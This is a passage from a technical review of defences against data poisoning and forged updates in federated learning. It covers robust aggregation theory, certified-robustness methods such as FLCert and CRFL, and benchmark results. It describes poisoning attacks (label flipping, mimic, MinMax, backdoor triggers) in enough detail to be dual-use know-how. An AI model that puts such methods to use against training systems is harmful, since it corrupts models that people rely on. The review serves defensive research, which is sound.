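Karimireddy and colleagues show that large models can avoid this limit. If a model has enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest gradients all shrink to zero at the same point, and disagreement among honest clients disappears towards the end of training. An attacker can then no longer pass off a harmful update as ordinary disagreement. Their theorem assumes that the honest gradients differ from their average by at most $B$ times the length of that average. Training then reaches a flat point if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule.

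They consider this kind of model typical of realistic settings. But the numerical condition is demanding. With 10% attackers and $c=1$, $B$ has to be below 0.41, so honest gradients can typically differ from their average by no more than 41% of its length. Gradients from clients with very different patients or photographs could easily exceed that limit early in training. Honest clients who label identical inputs differently break the assumption altogether, because no model can fit both sets of labels.

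### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Some of the error comes from the aggregation rules themselves, not from this limit. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. When the clients' data differed, the plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The three robust rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. When the clients' data were identically distributed, all four rules scored about 98% or more.

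The researchers then designed an attack, called mimic, that makes this worse. All the attackers copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. No filter can detect the copies by their content, because each is a genuine update. With 5 attackers among 25 clients, plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the geometric median, 64.3% for the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% for Krum.

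Bucketing reduces this problem by averaging updates in small random groups before applying a rule. Groups of $s$ clients cut the expected squared difference between honest inputs by a factor of $s$, but can multiply the share of contaminated inputs by $s$. With 10% attackers and a rule that tolerates almost half, the server could use groups of four. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with bucketing, Krum and the geometric median have an error proportional to the share of attackers, so it disappears when there are none. Under the mimic attack, groups of two raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2% and Krum's from 37.3% to 53.2%, but both remained less accurate than plain averaging.

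*Fixing by Mixing* objects that bucketing makes the groups more alike only on average over the random shuffles, and that a bad shuffle can leave them almost as different as before. The paper proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which uses no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies an ordinary rule.

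In the five-client example with $f=1$, each of the four positive updates becomes their average, 1.075. The −3.0 is averaged with its three nearest neighbours and becomes 0. The median of the mixed values is 1.075, exactly the honest average. But if the −3.0 is the hospital's, the result is as wrong as before.

Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. This bound is proportional to $f/n$ when attackers are well under half of the clients, so it matches the lower bound apart from constants. The constants are large enough that, when κ is 1, the formula gives an improvement only if fewer than one client in 17 is an attacker.

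The experiments went far beyond that range, and mixing still helped. One setting had 4 attackers among 17 clients, strongly skewed MNIST data and flipped labels. Without an attack, averaging reached a best accuracy of 98.0% during training.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.8% | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Geometric median | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
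| Coordinate-wise median | 33.3% | 70.2% | 93.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.9% | 70.2% | 94.8% |

The trimmed mean's κ already has the best possible order without mixing, yet the rule reached only 36.9%, while the geometric median, with a worse κ, reached 93.9%. A worst-case coefficient is evidently a poor guide to which rule will handle flipped labels best. The comparison also lacks an important row, the plain average under attack.

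### Whether tampered data can do what forged updates can

The proofs above assume that attackers can send anything. Two groups of researchers have reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether that assumption suits tampered data.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can convert any gradient attack into data poisoning if the system is personalised and has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. In a personalised system, each client gets its own model. The guarantee means, broadly, that the system is very likely to learn nearly the right model for a client that supplies enough honest data.

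The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the proof as constructive. The attacker chooses the model they want the system to learn and uses it to label randomly generated inputs. The guarantee that the system learns faithfully from honest data then helps the attacker, because the system will also learn faithfully from data made to resemble it. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that known impossibility results for Byzantine attackers also apply to data poisoning when data differs greatly between clients. According to the survey, their attack succeeded in experiments on federated linear regression and classification.

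Standard FedAvg gives everyone the same model, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. The attacker also has to supply enough invented data, which goes beyond relabelling the data a client already holds. The equivalence can't hold for every update in every network, because in the earlier example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, no data can produce a gradient of 50.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot studied data poisoning in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024). According to Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), that paper found similar guarantees on training error whether attackers forge updates or poison data. On this view, rules designed for forged updates are also the right ones for poisoned data.

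Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that these optimality results assume poisoned clients can disturb training without limit. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on the task. In linear regression with squared error, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the label, so a client that changes a label from 10 to 10 million can produce an enormous gradient. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, which limits how much a wrong one can disturb training.

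### When the plain average has the better guarantee

Suppose that a share $d$ of equally weighted clients hold poisoned data. Let $\bar g$ be the honest clients' average gradient and $\bar p$ the poisoned clients' average. The server's plain mean is $(1-d)\bar g + d\bar p$, so its error is

$$\lVert (1-d)\bar g + d\bar p - \bar g \rVert = d\,\lVert \bar p - \bar g \rVert \le dA$$

if every poisoned gradient lies within a distance $A$ of the honest average. In the five-client example, $d$ is 0.2 and the −3.0 lies 4.075 from the honest average, so the mean should move by 0.815. It does, from 1.075 to 0.26.

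For robust rules, Peng and colleagues use a bound of the form ρξ, where ξ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. The factor ρ depends on the rule, but no rule can have a ρ below the smaller of $d/(1-2d)$ and 1. The bound doesn't depend on $A$, so the guarantee holds against forged updates of any size, but it gets weaker as honest clients become more varied.

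The table applies these formulas to ten clients, one of them poisoned. Each entry is the largest error a guarantee allows in one round. The FABA rule repeatedly drops the update farthest from the current average.

| Rule | Similar clients, limited tampering (ξ = 0.4, A = 4) | Varied clients, limited tampering (ξ = 4, A = 4) | Varied clients, forged update (ξ = 4, A = 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40 |
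| Lowest bound any robust rule could have | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FABA | 0.11 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Centred clipping | 0.62 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

With one poisoned client in ten, the mean has a better guarantee than any robust rule could have when $A$ is less than 1.25 times ξ. A robust rule's bound must hold for every possible set of updates, so the rule may do much better than its bound on the gradients that flipped labels produce.

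Three theorems extend the comparison to the end of training, where δ is the share of clients that are poisoned. Under Theorem 7, the average squared gradient with a robust rule settles at no more than 15ρ²ξ². Theorem 8 gives an upper bound of 15δ²A² for the mean and does not require poisoned clients to be a minority. By Theorem 9, no algorithm that treats the clients interchangeably can guarantee less than δ² min(A², ξ²)/8. If the honest clients vary so much that ξ is about as large as A, the mean's upper bound matches this lower bound except for a constant factor of 120, which is what Peng and colleagues mean by "order-optimal". With A = ξ = 4 and one poisoned client in ten, the lower bound is 0.02 and the mean's upper bound is 2.4.

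Peng and colleagues' lower bound contains δ² where Karimireddy and colleagues' contains δ, but the two agree because they measure heterogeneity differently. Karimireddy and colleagues use the variance across honest clients, while Peng and colleagues use how far the most unusual honest client is from the rest. If a small share δ of honest clients lies at a distance ξ from the others, the variance is about δξ². Multiplying this by the δ in Karimireddy and colleagues' bound gives about δ²ξ², which matches Peng and colleagues' bound.

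The paper's title also overstates its theorems. When few clients are poisoned, FABA and the trimmed mean also match the lower bound in order, according to the paper's summary. That summary omits a factor that appears in the proof for the trimmed mean and can be as large as the number of honest clients. The mean has a clear theoretical advantage over FABA as the poisoned share approaches a third, and over the trimmed mean as it approaches a half, because the bounds for those methods then grow without limit.

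### Testing the assumptions

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on $A$ only for softmax regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layers. Each example contributes its input multiplied by the gap between the label and the predicted probability, and that gap always lies between −1 and 1, whatever the label. The limit therefore depends on the size of the inputs, and the proof assumes that attackers don't change them. An attacker who could multiply the inputs by a thousand would raise the limit by the same factor, but this isn't possible when inputs have a fixed range, as pixels do.

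No such proof exists for neural networks. The three theorems do not require a convex error function, so they can apply to a network that meets their assumptions, but whether it does has to be measured. Peng and colleagues tracked $A$ and ξ while training small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. $A$ stayed limited, and it was close to ξ when each class belonged to a single client. The networks used a function with a kink, which strictly violates the smoothness assumption, but Peng and colleagues argue that training rarely lands on the kink.

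The robust rules need information that the mean does not. The paper treats the number of honest clients as unknown, but its versions of FABA and the trimmed mean use the exact number of poisoned clients to decide how many updates to remove. Its analysis of centred clipping uses both the poisoned share and the spread of the honest updates to set the clipping limit. Nearest-neighbour mixing also needs the number of poisoned clients, $f$, which an operator rarely knows.

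### What happened in the experiments

Peng and colleagues flipped the labels of one of ten clients, changing each digit $b$ to $9-b$. When they divided MNIST evenly among the clients and trained softmax regression, the mean performed clearly worse than the robust rules. When each client held a single class, the mean performed best, both for softmax regression and for the neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In this single-class setting, the ranking was the same under a second attack, which relabels examples with the class the current model considers least likely. The mean also generally performed best in this setting with two or three poisoned clients.

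The most informative experiment trained a small network on MNIST and varied both the skew of the data and the share of labels flipped at the poisoned client. The mean was the most accurate of the five rules in 21 of 36 combinations, but when every label was flipped, it was the most accurate only at the most extreme skew. The table shows part of the results. The Dirichlet parameter is the α introduced earlier, and a smaller value means that clients' data differ more from one another.

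| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

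At a parameter of 0.1, which already means strong skew, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 percentage points, so a practitioner who took the paper's title as general advice would have chosen a worse method here.

In the two rows for 0.01, the mean finished with the highest accuracy because it started higher. Flipping all the labels lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, slightly more than for any other rule. The robust rules had already lost between 3 and 14 points before any attack, because they gave too little weight to honest clients. "More robust" is an odd description of the mean's result, though an operator who cares about final accuracy would still prefer the mean.

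A better argument for the mean is its worst result in the same data. *Fixing by Mixing* recommends judging rules this way, and across all 36 combinations the mean never fell below 83.1%. Other rules fell as low as 81.5% (centred clipping), 78.6% (LFighter), 74.4% (FABA) and 72.6% (the trimmed mean). The mean was therefore the safest choice for someone who didn't know how varied the clients were, at least when one client in ten flipped labels and the dataset was easy.

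### Performance on new examples

Most of this theory concerns how well the model fits the clients' existing data. Boudou and colleagues study generalisation, which is how well the model performs on examples it hasn't seen. They use uniform stability, which measures how much the model's error on any example can change when one honest client replaces one training example. A larger possible change gives a weaker guarantee on new data.

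With $n$ clients, $f$ of them attackers, one aggregation rule averages the $n-f$ gradients that vary least in any one direction. For convex error functions, poisoned data adds a term of order $f/(n-f)$ to the rule's stability bound. Byzantine attackers add a term of at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when they make up a third or more of the clients. With 40 attackers among 100 clients, the two terms are 0.67 and 1.41, leaving out constants.

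In the proof, Byzantine attackers are more powerful than clients with poisoned data because they can watch the messages between honest clients and the server, notice that a single example has changed, and respond by sending something completely different. A client whose data was fixed before training began can't react this way, and the error function also limits the gradients it can send.

This is the first proof that the two kinds of attacker differ in their effect on generalisation, but it applies narrowly. Below one third attackers, Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for the Byzantine case and rely on numerical experiments, so the gap is unproven when 20% of clients are attackers, the share many experiments use. The proof also assumes convexity, which excludes neural networks. Even the smaller term, for poisoned data, is very large compared with ordinary learning. If the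 60 honest clients in the example hold 500 training examples each, a single training example would normally contribute on the order of 1/30,000 to the same bound, about 20,000 times less than the poisoned data does.

### Which attacker fits tampered data

For hospitals training an image classifier, the limited attacker of Peng and colleagues is a reasonable model of mislabelled scans, because pixel values have a fixed range, the list of diagnoses is fixed, and the hospitals' software computes the gradients correctly. The attack that relabels examples according to the current model fits less well, because someone has to read the model and change the data during training. For reinsurers predicting the size of claims with squared error, the Byzantine model fits better even if nobody tampers with the software, because a single wildly wrong figure can produce an extremely large gradient.

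Peng and colleagues assume that clients' datasets are equal in size. FedAvg weights each client by its number of examples, so $d$ is the poisoned clients' share of all the examples. A poisoned client can therefore increase $d$ by adding invented records, without forging an update.

The choice also depends on how sure the operator is that clients run the correct software. If clients do run it and their data has fixed limits, the mean's error can't exceed $dA$, and a robust rule may reduce accuracy more than the tampering would. If even one client can forge its update, the mean has no guarantee.

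## Certificates for individual predictions

A certificate covers one prediction of one trained system. For a given scan, the operator gets a label and a number of clients, and no attack by that many clients or fewer could have changed the label. A convergence proof describes the model as a whole, so a model with such a proof can still misclassify a particular scan.

Researchers summarise certificates as certified accuracy, which at $m$ malicious clients is the share of test examples that the system labels correctly and whose certificates cover at least $m$ clients. Accuracy on the test set can't fall below this figure, whatever the $m$ clients do. For plain FedAvg, certified accuracy drops to zero at $m=1$, because a single client that can send any update controls the average.

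### Voting among many models

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, get certificates by training many models instead of one. Each model is trained on data from a random group of $k$ of the $n$ clients, using any aggregation rule, and the system returns the label that most models predict. A malicious client can corrupt only the models it helped to train.

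There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, and $\binom{n-m}{k}$ of them contain none of the $m$ malicious clients. The share of models that the attackers can touch is therefore

$$s = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the worst case, every one of these models would have voted for the winning label $y$ and now votes for the runner-up $z$. The winner's share of the vote, $p_y$, falls by $s$, and the runner-up's share, $p_z$, rises by $s$. The label survives if

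$$p_y - p_z > 2s$$

With 100 clients and groups of 10, each client belongs to a tenth of the groups, so a gap above 0.20 is enough to certify a prediction against one malicious client. The required gap rises quickly as the number of malicious clients increases.

| Malicious clients among 100 | Share of models touched | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 41.6% | 0.83 |
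| 6 | 47.8% | 0.96 |
| 7 | 53.3% | Impossible |

Even a unanimous vote can certify a prediction against no more than six malicious clients. Splitting the clients into groups of two would raise that maximum to 29, but each model would then learn from only two clients' data.

The certificate applies even if an attack has already happened. If the gap in the observed votes is above $2s$, replacing any $m$ clients with honest ones would leave the label unchanged, so a system with only honest clients would have given the same label.

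Cao and colleagues prove that no better condition is possible without assumptions about how the models learn. The condition treats a model trained with even one malicious client as entirely under the attacker's control. That is reasonable when the client forges its updates and the server simply averages them, but very pessimistic when one hospital with mislabelled scans trains alongside nine honest ones. Cao and colleagues suggest using the structure of the training algorithm to get stronger guarantees, which could help most against tampered data.

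### Estimating the vote

With 100 clients in groups of 10, there are about 17 trillion possible models, so the server trains only a random sample of them. It then uses a statistical lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote across all possible models, which makes the certificates weaker. In an experiment on MNIST with 1,000 clients, groups of 10 and 500 models, certified accuracy reached zero at 61 malicious clients. If the vote shares were known exactly, predictions could be certified against up to 66. The limit is lower in the experiment because, even when all 500 models agree, the bound on the winning label's share is only 96.8%, as it has to hold for all 10,000 test images at once with 99.9% confidence.

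*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version that avoids this estimate because the server can count the votes exactly. The server assigns each client to exactly one group by hashing its user ID, and trains one model per group. A client can't choose its group because its ID is fixed at registration. Since $m$ malicious clients can affect at most $m$ models, a lead of more than $2m$ votes is always enough to certify the prediction.

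The difference is largest when there are few models. With 20 models on CIFAR-10, the version with random groups could not certify any prediction against even one malicious client. If all 20 models agree, the statistical lower bound on the winning label's true share is only about 45%, which is less than a majority.

### Certified accuracy so far

The table gives results for MNIST. In the uneven splits with 1,000 clients, about half or about 90% of a typical client's images show the same digit, depending on the split.

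| Method | Clients | Division of the data | Malicious clients | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of 10, 500 models (2021) | 1,000 | Even | 20 (2%) | 88% |
| Random groups of 10, 500 models (2021) | 1,000 | 90% one digit | 10 (1%) | 83% |
| FLCert, 500 separate groups (2022) | 1,000 | Even | 100 (10%) | 81% |
| FLCert, 500 separate groups (2022) | 1,000 | Half one digit | 100 (10%) | 74% |

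Much of the progress from 2% to 10% malicious clients comes from using smaller groups, which average two clients in the later experiment. This works on MNIST because a model can learn to read digits from very little data. On a harder task, models trained by pairs of clients might be too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

Cao and colleagues also tested FLCert on images carrying a backdoor trigger. Certified accuracy was similar to that on ordinary images, because a model trained only by honest clients hasn't learned to respond to a small trigger. The certificate doesn't cover changes made to an image at prediction time that would also fool honestly trained models. It also doesn't hold if one person registers more fake phones than it allows for, since each phone counts towards the limit as a separate client.

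Training so many models need not mean more work for the clients. In *FLCert*, each client took part in 100 rounds for its own group's model, the same average workload as joining a tenth of 1,000 rounds for a single model. Certified accuracy at 100 malicious clients was 73%, one percentage point below its maximum. Prediction needs more storage and computation, because the system has to store and run all 500 models. Storing 500 networks with 1.7 million four-byte parameters each takes 3.4 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone keyboard. Without an attack, the vote is also less accurate than a single model trained by all the clients.

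### Noise on the model

*CRFL* (Certifiably Robust Federated Learning; Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains only one model. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual, shrinks the entire model if its parameter vector is longer than a limit $\rho$, and adds random noise before the next round. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and returns the label that most of them predict, so a small change to the model's parameters has little effect on the vote.

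The certificate limits how far the attackers can alter each poisoned example. If $R$ attackers behave alike, the permitted change is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{R\,a\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2P}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the attacked round, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are bounds on the vote shares of the top two labels. $L$ limits how strongly a change in the data can affect the gradient. The attacker's strength, $a$, is the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the share of its examples that are poisoned. Doubling the number of attackers of the same strength halves the permitted change.

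$P$ accounts for the rounds after the attack, in which honest training and fresh noise can undo the damage. Each of these rounds multiplies $P$ by a factor that depends on the ratio $\rho/\sigma$. At a ratio of 2, the factor is 0.954, and a hundred rounds make the permitted change ten times as large. The default settings that Cao and colleagues list for CRFL give a ratio of 1,500, where the factor is practically 1. Xie and colleagues found that longer training did not increase the largest change they could certify, which they attribute to numerical problems. With a ratio that high, longer training would bring almost no benefit even if the arithmetic were exact.

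The theorem covers only attacks in which all attackers poison their data in the same single round and train on clean data in every other round. It does not cover a hospital whose archive was mislabelled before training began, because the bad labels affect every round. Xie and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for attacks at regular intervals. The theorem also requires a convex error function, and their experiments use logistic regression because computing $L$ efficiently for general neural networks is an open problem. Their value of $L$ assumes that the attacker changes an example's input but not its label, so label flipping would need a different value.

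Cao and colleagues object that a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against even one such client. This is a fair comparison for an operator who wants protection from any attack. But CRFL's guarantee is for changes of limited size, so it can be useful if something else enforces that limit. The operator also has to assume values for the number of attackers and their strength, which the server can't observe.

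More noise extends the certificate but reduces accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a backdoor that exceeded its certified limit. Adding enough noise for the certificate to cover the backdoor stopped it but caused a huge loss of accuracy.

### Certificates from privacy

Clipping and noise can also provide certificates if the server adds enough noise for differential privacy, which limits how much any one client can affect the trained model. If one client's data changes, the probability of any outcome can grow by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

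Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this limit into a number of malicious clients. If δ is small enough to ignore, the predicted label can't change as long as the number of malicious clients is below

$$K \approx \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

where $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the model's average confidence in its top two labels. With confidences of 0.90 and 0.05, an ε of 1 gives a $K$ of 1.4 and covers one malicious client. An ε of 0.1 would cover 14, but only if the confidences stayed the same. In practice the extra noise makes the model less certain, so Xie and colleagues found that moderate privacy gave the best certificates and very strong privacy made them worse. Greater heterogeneity also reduced the number of attackers they could certify against.

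This certificate holds against any attack by the permitted number of clients, and the operator needs only one model design and one privacy guarantee. However, the confidences are averages over the randomness of training, so estimating them well requires training many times, and the guarantee applies to the average prediction rather than to the model from a single run.

Xie and colleagues also certify predictions against a limited number of poisoned examples by having clients add noise during their own training. This certificate suits attacks that only poison data, but an attacker who can tamper with all of a client's examples may easily exceed the limit.

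### Large models

Voting takes more memory and computation as models grow. Twenty copies of a language model with 7 billion two-byte parameters need 280 gigabytes, and each answer takes 20 times the computation of a single model. To save memory, all groups could share a fixed pretrained model and each train only a small set of added parameters. With 10 million such parameters per group, the 20 additions would take 0.4 gigabytes, but the system would still have to run the model 20 times for each answer. The certificate would not cover tampering with the shared model.

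*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) offers some evidence that certificates can work on top of large pretrained models, though the evidence does not come from a federated setting. Its method, LeFCert, adapts such a model to a new task using a few labelled examples and text descriptions of the classes. On CIFAR-FS, a set of small images for this kind of task, it reached 96% certified accuracy against up to three poisoned examples, but a single client could tamper with far more.

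Generated text is harder to certify than a single prediction. Cao and colleagues tested FLCert on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, where each prediction is one choice from a list. A longer answer consists of many such choices, each dependent on the words before it, so certifying the whole answer this way would require the leading word to have a wide enough margin at every step.

### Clients with different data

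Uneven data weakens voting because a small group may lack examples of some classes. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by spreading clients with similar data across different groups. The server infers which clients hold similar data by comparing their updates after one pass through that data. In the experiments, 100 clients each hold only two of the ten classes, and ideally each of the 20 groups contains all ten.

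On MNIST with 50 training images per client, certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert. It was still above 60% with nine malicious clients. That is close to the most that 20 votes can certify, so nearly all the models must have agreed on most images. Without an attack, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 90.2% and 89.7%. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, were less stable. With 50 or 500 images per client, the server misjudged the types of data in one of ten trials.

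Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients can influence the grouping by manipulating their updates, which weakens the reported certified accuracies as guarantees. FLCert's proof relies on a malicious client affecting only its own group, but in CARVY-FL a misleading update could also move honest clients between groups. The researchers measured certified accuracy on groups formed without an attacker, so an attack that produces worse groups could push accuracy below the reported figures.

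Careful grouping also requires many clients to hold each kind of data. In these experiments, 20 clients held each pair of classes, enough for one in every group. If only one hospital has patients with a rare disease, only one of the 20 models can learn to recognise it, and the other 19 will outvote it. A different voting rule can't solve this, because a prediction certified against one malicious client must stay the same whatever any one client's data contains. So no method can certify a diagnosis against five malicious clients if the system gets it right only because of data from five hospitals.

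## Experiments on tampering that lowers accuracy

Experiments measure the damage that particular attacks did, which is often much less than the worst that an attacker could do within the limit a certificate covers. Many of the experiments on accuracy use flipped labels, because anyone who can edit a dataset can flip its labels.

### Early experiments with flipped labels

Tolpegin and colleagues were among the first to measure label flipping in federated training. In 2020 they divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST evenly among 50 clients and trained for 200 rounds. The server averaged five clients' models in each round. Between 2% and 50% of the clients relabelled every example of one class as another. They mainly measured recall, the share of a class's test images that the model recognises.

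When malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats, the damage grew faster than the number of malicious clients. Dog recall fell by 7.9 percentage points with 10% malicious clients, 25.4 with 20% and 49.5 with 30%. On Fashion-MNIST, relabelling coats as shirts reduced coat recall by about 7 points with 4% malicious clients and 29 with 20%. The harm was largely limited to the classes involved in the relabelling. With 10% malicious clients, recall for the other eight classes changed by no more than 0.34 points in total.

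These experiments don't support the idea that an attack works best on classes the model already confuses. When 10% of clients were malicious, relabelling airplanes as birds lowered recall for airplanes by 10.2 points, a larger drop than for dogs, even though the untampered model rarely mistook an airplane for a bird.

The timing of the attack made a large difference. If the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually finished about as accurate as an untampered one. If they started after round 75, the result depended heavily on the last few rounds. Recall for the dog class ended at 57.5% when the final round included at least one malicious client and at 73.1% when it included none.

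The small rounds help explain this sensitivity. With five clients per round, one malicious client supplies a fifth of the average. If a tenth of all phones were malicious and each round used 5,000 phones, the malicious share would almost always be between 9% and 11%, so the final round would matter much less.

Tolpegin and colleagues also proposed a way to find the attackers. Over many rounds, the server collects the part of each update that feeds the output for a suspected class, reduces it to two dimensions and plots the results. Updates from malicious and honest clients formed visibly separate clusters when attackers made up 2% to 20% of clients. The only evidence is these plots, with no rates of missed attackers or false alarms. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues add in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) that the server must either know which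 class is under attack or try them all, and that Tolpegin and colleagues tested the method only on evenly divided data and simple models.

Later researchers gave the attacker more options. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes attackers who generate their own poisoned examples, and others who use the shared model to find classes with similar features, then flip labels between them. Researchers also began to use larger networks and uneven data, and to compare many defences in the same experiment.

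### The FLPoison benchmark

FLPoison, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2025, combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for 2,040 settings in all. In FedSGD, each client sends one gradient per round. In FedOpt, clients train for longer before reporting and the server weights them equally, which makes it a form of FedAvg. The data is either divided evenly or skewed with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

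All clients take part in every round. In the FedOpt runs, 4 of 20 clients are malicious, and those that poison data tamper with about 32% of their images. The attackers therefore poison only about 6.4% of all the training data.

The next table compares label flipping with the eight attacks that forge updates. Each figure is the model's accuracy averaged over the defences, both algorithms and both divisions of the data.

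| Attack | What a malicious client does | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trains normally | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Label flipping | Changes labels, then trains normally | 91.5% | 70.1% |
| Gaussian | Sends random numbers | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | Reverses its update | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| ALIE | Shifts parameters slightly, within the honest clients' spread | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner product manipulation | Reverses the honest clients' combined update | 56.4% | 65.5% |
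| Fang | Searches for a harmful update that Krum will select | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| MinMax | Keeps its largest distance from honest updates within their normal range | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| MinSum | Does the same with the total distance | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | Copies one honest client's update | 93.7% | 65.5% |

Label flipping lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, seven of the eight forging attacks lowered it by 29 to 39 points.

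The experimental set-up explains part of this gap. Clients that flipped labels tampered with about a third of their data, whereas a client that forges its update controls the whole update. The benchmark's version of label flipping also tries to make the model predict a chosen wrong label, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of its success. On average, the model predicted the chosen label in 26.6% of cases on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10. Some of those errors would probably occur without an attack.

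Skewed data lowered accuracy more than flipped labels did. Under FedSGD on CIFAR-10, average accuracy with no attack fell from 74.7% with evenly divided data to 63.0% with skewed data. Label flipping lowered accuracy by a further 1.9 points with evenly divided data and 1.0 point with skewed data.

Skewed data helped attackers who forge updates far more than those who only flip labels. With FedSGD on MNIST, accuracy under the MinSum attack was 87.9% when data was evenly distributed across clients and 26.0% when it was skewed. When honest updates are far apart, an attacker can send a more harmful update without standing out. Clients that only flip labels don't adjust their updates to take advantage of this.

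### When tampered data is as harmful

Even in this benchmark, tampered data sometimes did at least as much damage as attacks on model updates. ALIE did no more damage than label flipping on CIFAR-10, and mimic did less on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALIE's poor result to a setting that made its changes too small, so a better-tuned attack might have done more harm.

The share of attackers matters more. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) tested label flipping with ten clients, half of them malicious. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 36.7% with plain averaging, 34.7% with the trimmed mean and 41.3% with the coordinate-wise median. These losses are larger than those from any forging attack in FLPoison's averages, but far fewer clients were malicious in FLPoison's FedOpt runs.

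In the same experiment, Krum and Multi-Krum both lost about half their accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 Krum stayed at about 60% and Multi-Krum fell only from 66.6% to 65.1%. Neither is guaranteed to work when half the clients are malicious, so success on one dataset is little reason to expect it on another. The paper's own method, which groups clients by loss, stayed within about two points of its unattacked accuracy on all three datasets.

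Backdoors are another exception. In FLPoison, a backdoor planted through data alone succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences. The five hybrid attacks, which also interfered with training or updates, all succeeded less often.

### Results for each defence

FLPoison's results for individual defences are averages over all seven data attacks, including the five hybrids, with no separate figures for label flipping.

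The benchmark includes two defences not described earlier. DnC finds the direction in which a sample of the parameters varies most across clients, and removes the clients farthest along it. Auror finds parameters on which the clients split into two distant groups, and keeps the clients in the majority.

The table gives accuracy in percent, rounded to whole numbers. The columns for data attacks average results over the two training algorithms, and those for forged updates also average over the two ways of dividing the data. A dash marks a defence that failed to run because its settings did not suit the task.

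| Defence | MNIST, data attacks, even | MNIST, data attacks, skewed | CIFAR-10, data attacks, even | CIFAR-10, data attacks, skewed | MNIST, forged updates | CIFAR-10, forged updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90 | 89 | 66 | 62 | 62 | 57 |
| Krum | 96 | 81 | 74 | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| Multi-Krum | 97 | 88 | 74 | 62 | 57 | 65 |
| Trimmed mean | 90 | 88 | 71 | 69 | 59 | 62 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97 | 84 | 76 | 72 | 73 | 69 |
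| Bulyan | 97 | 78 | 73 | 58 | 56 | 63 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 97 | 93 | 76 | 75 | 60 | 67 |
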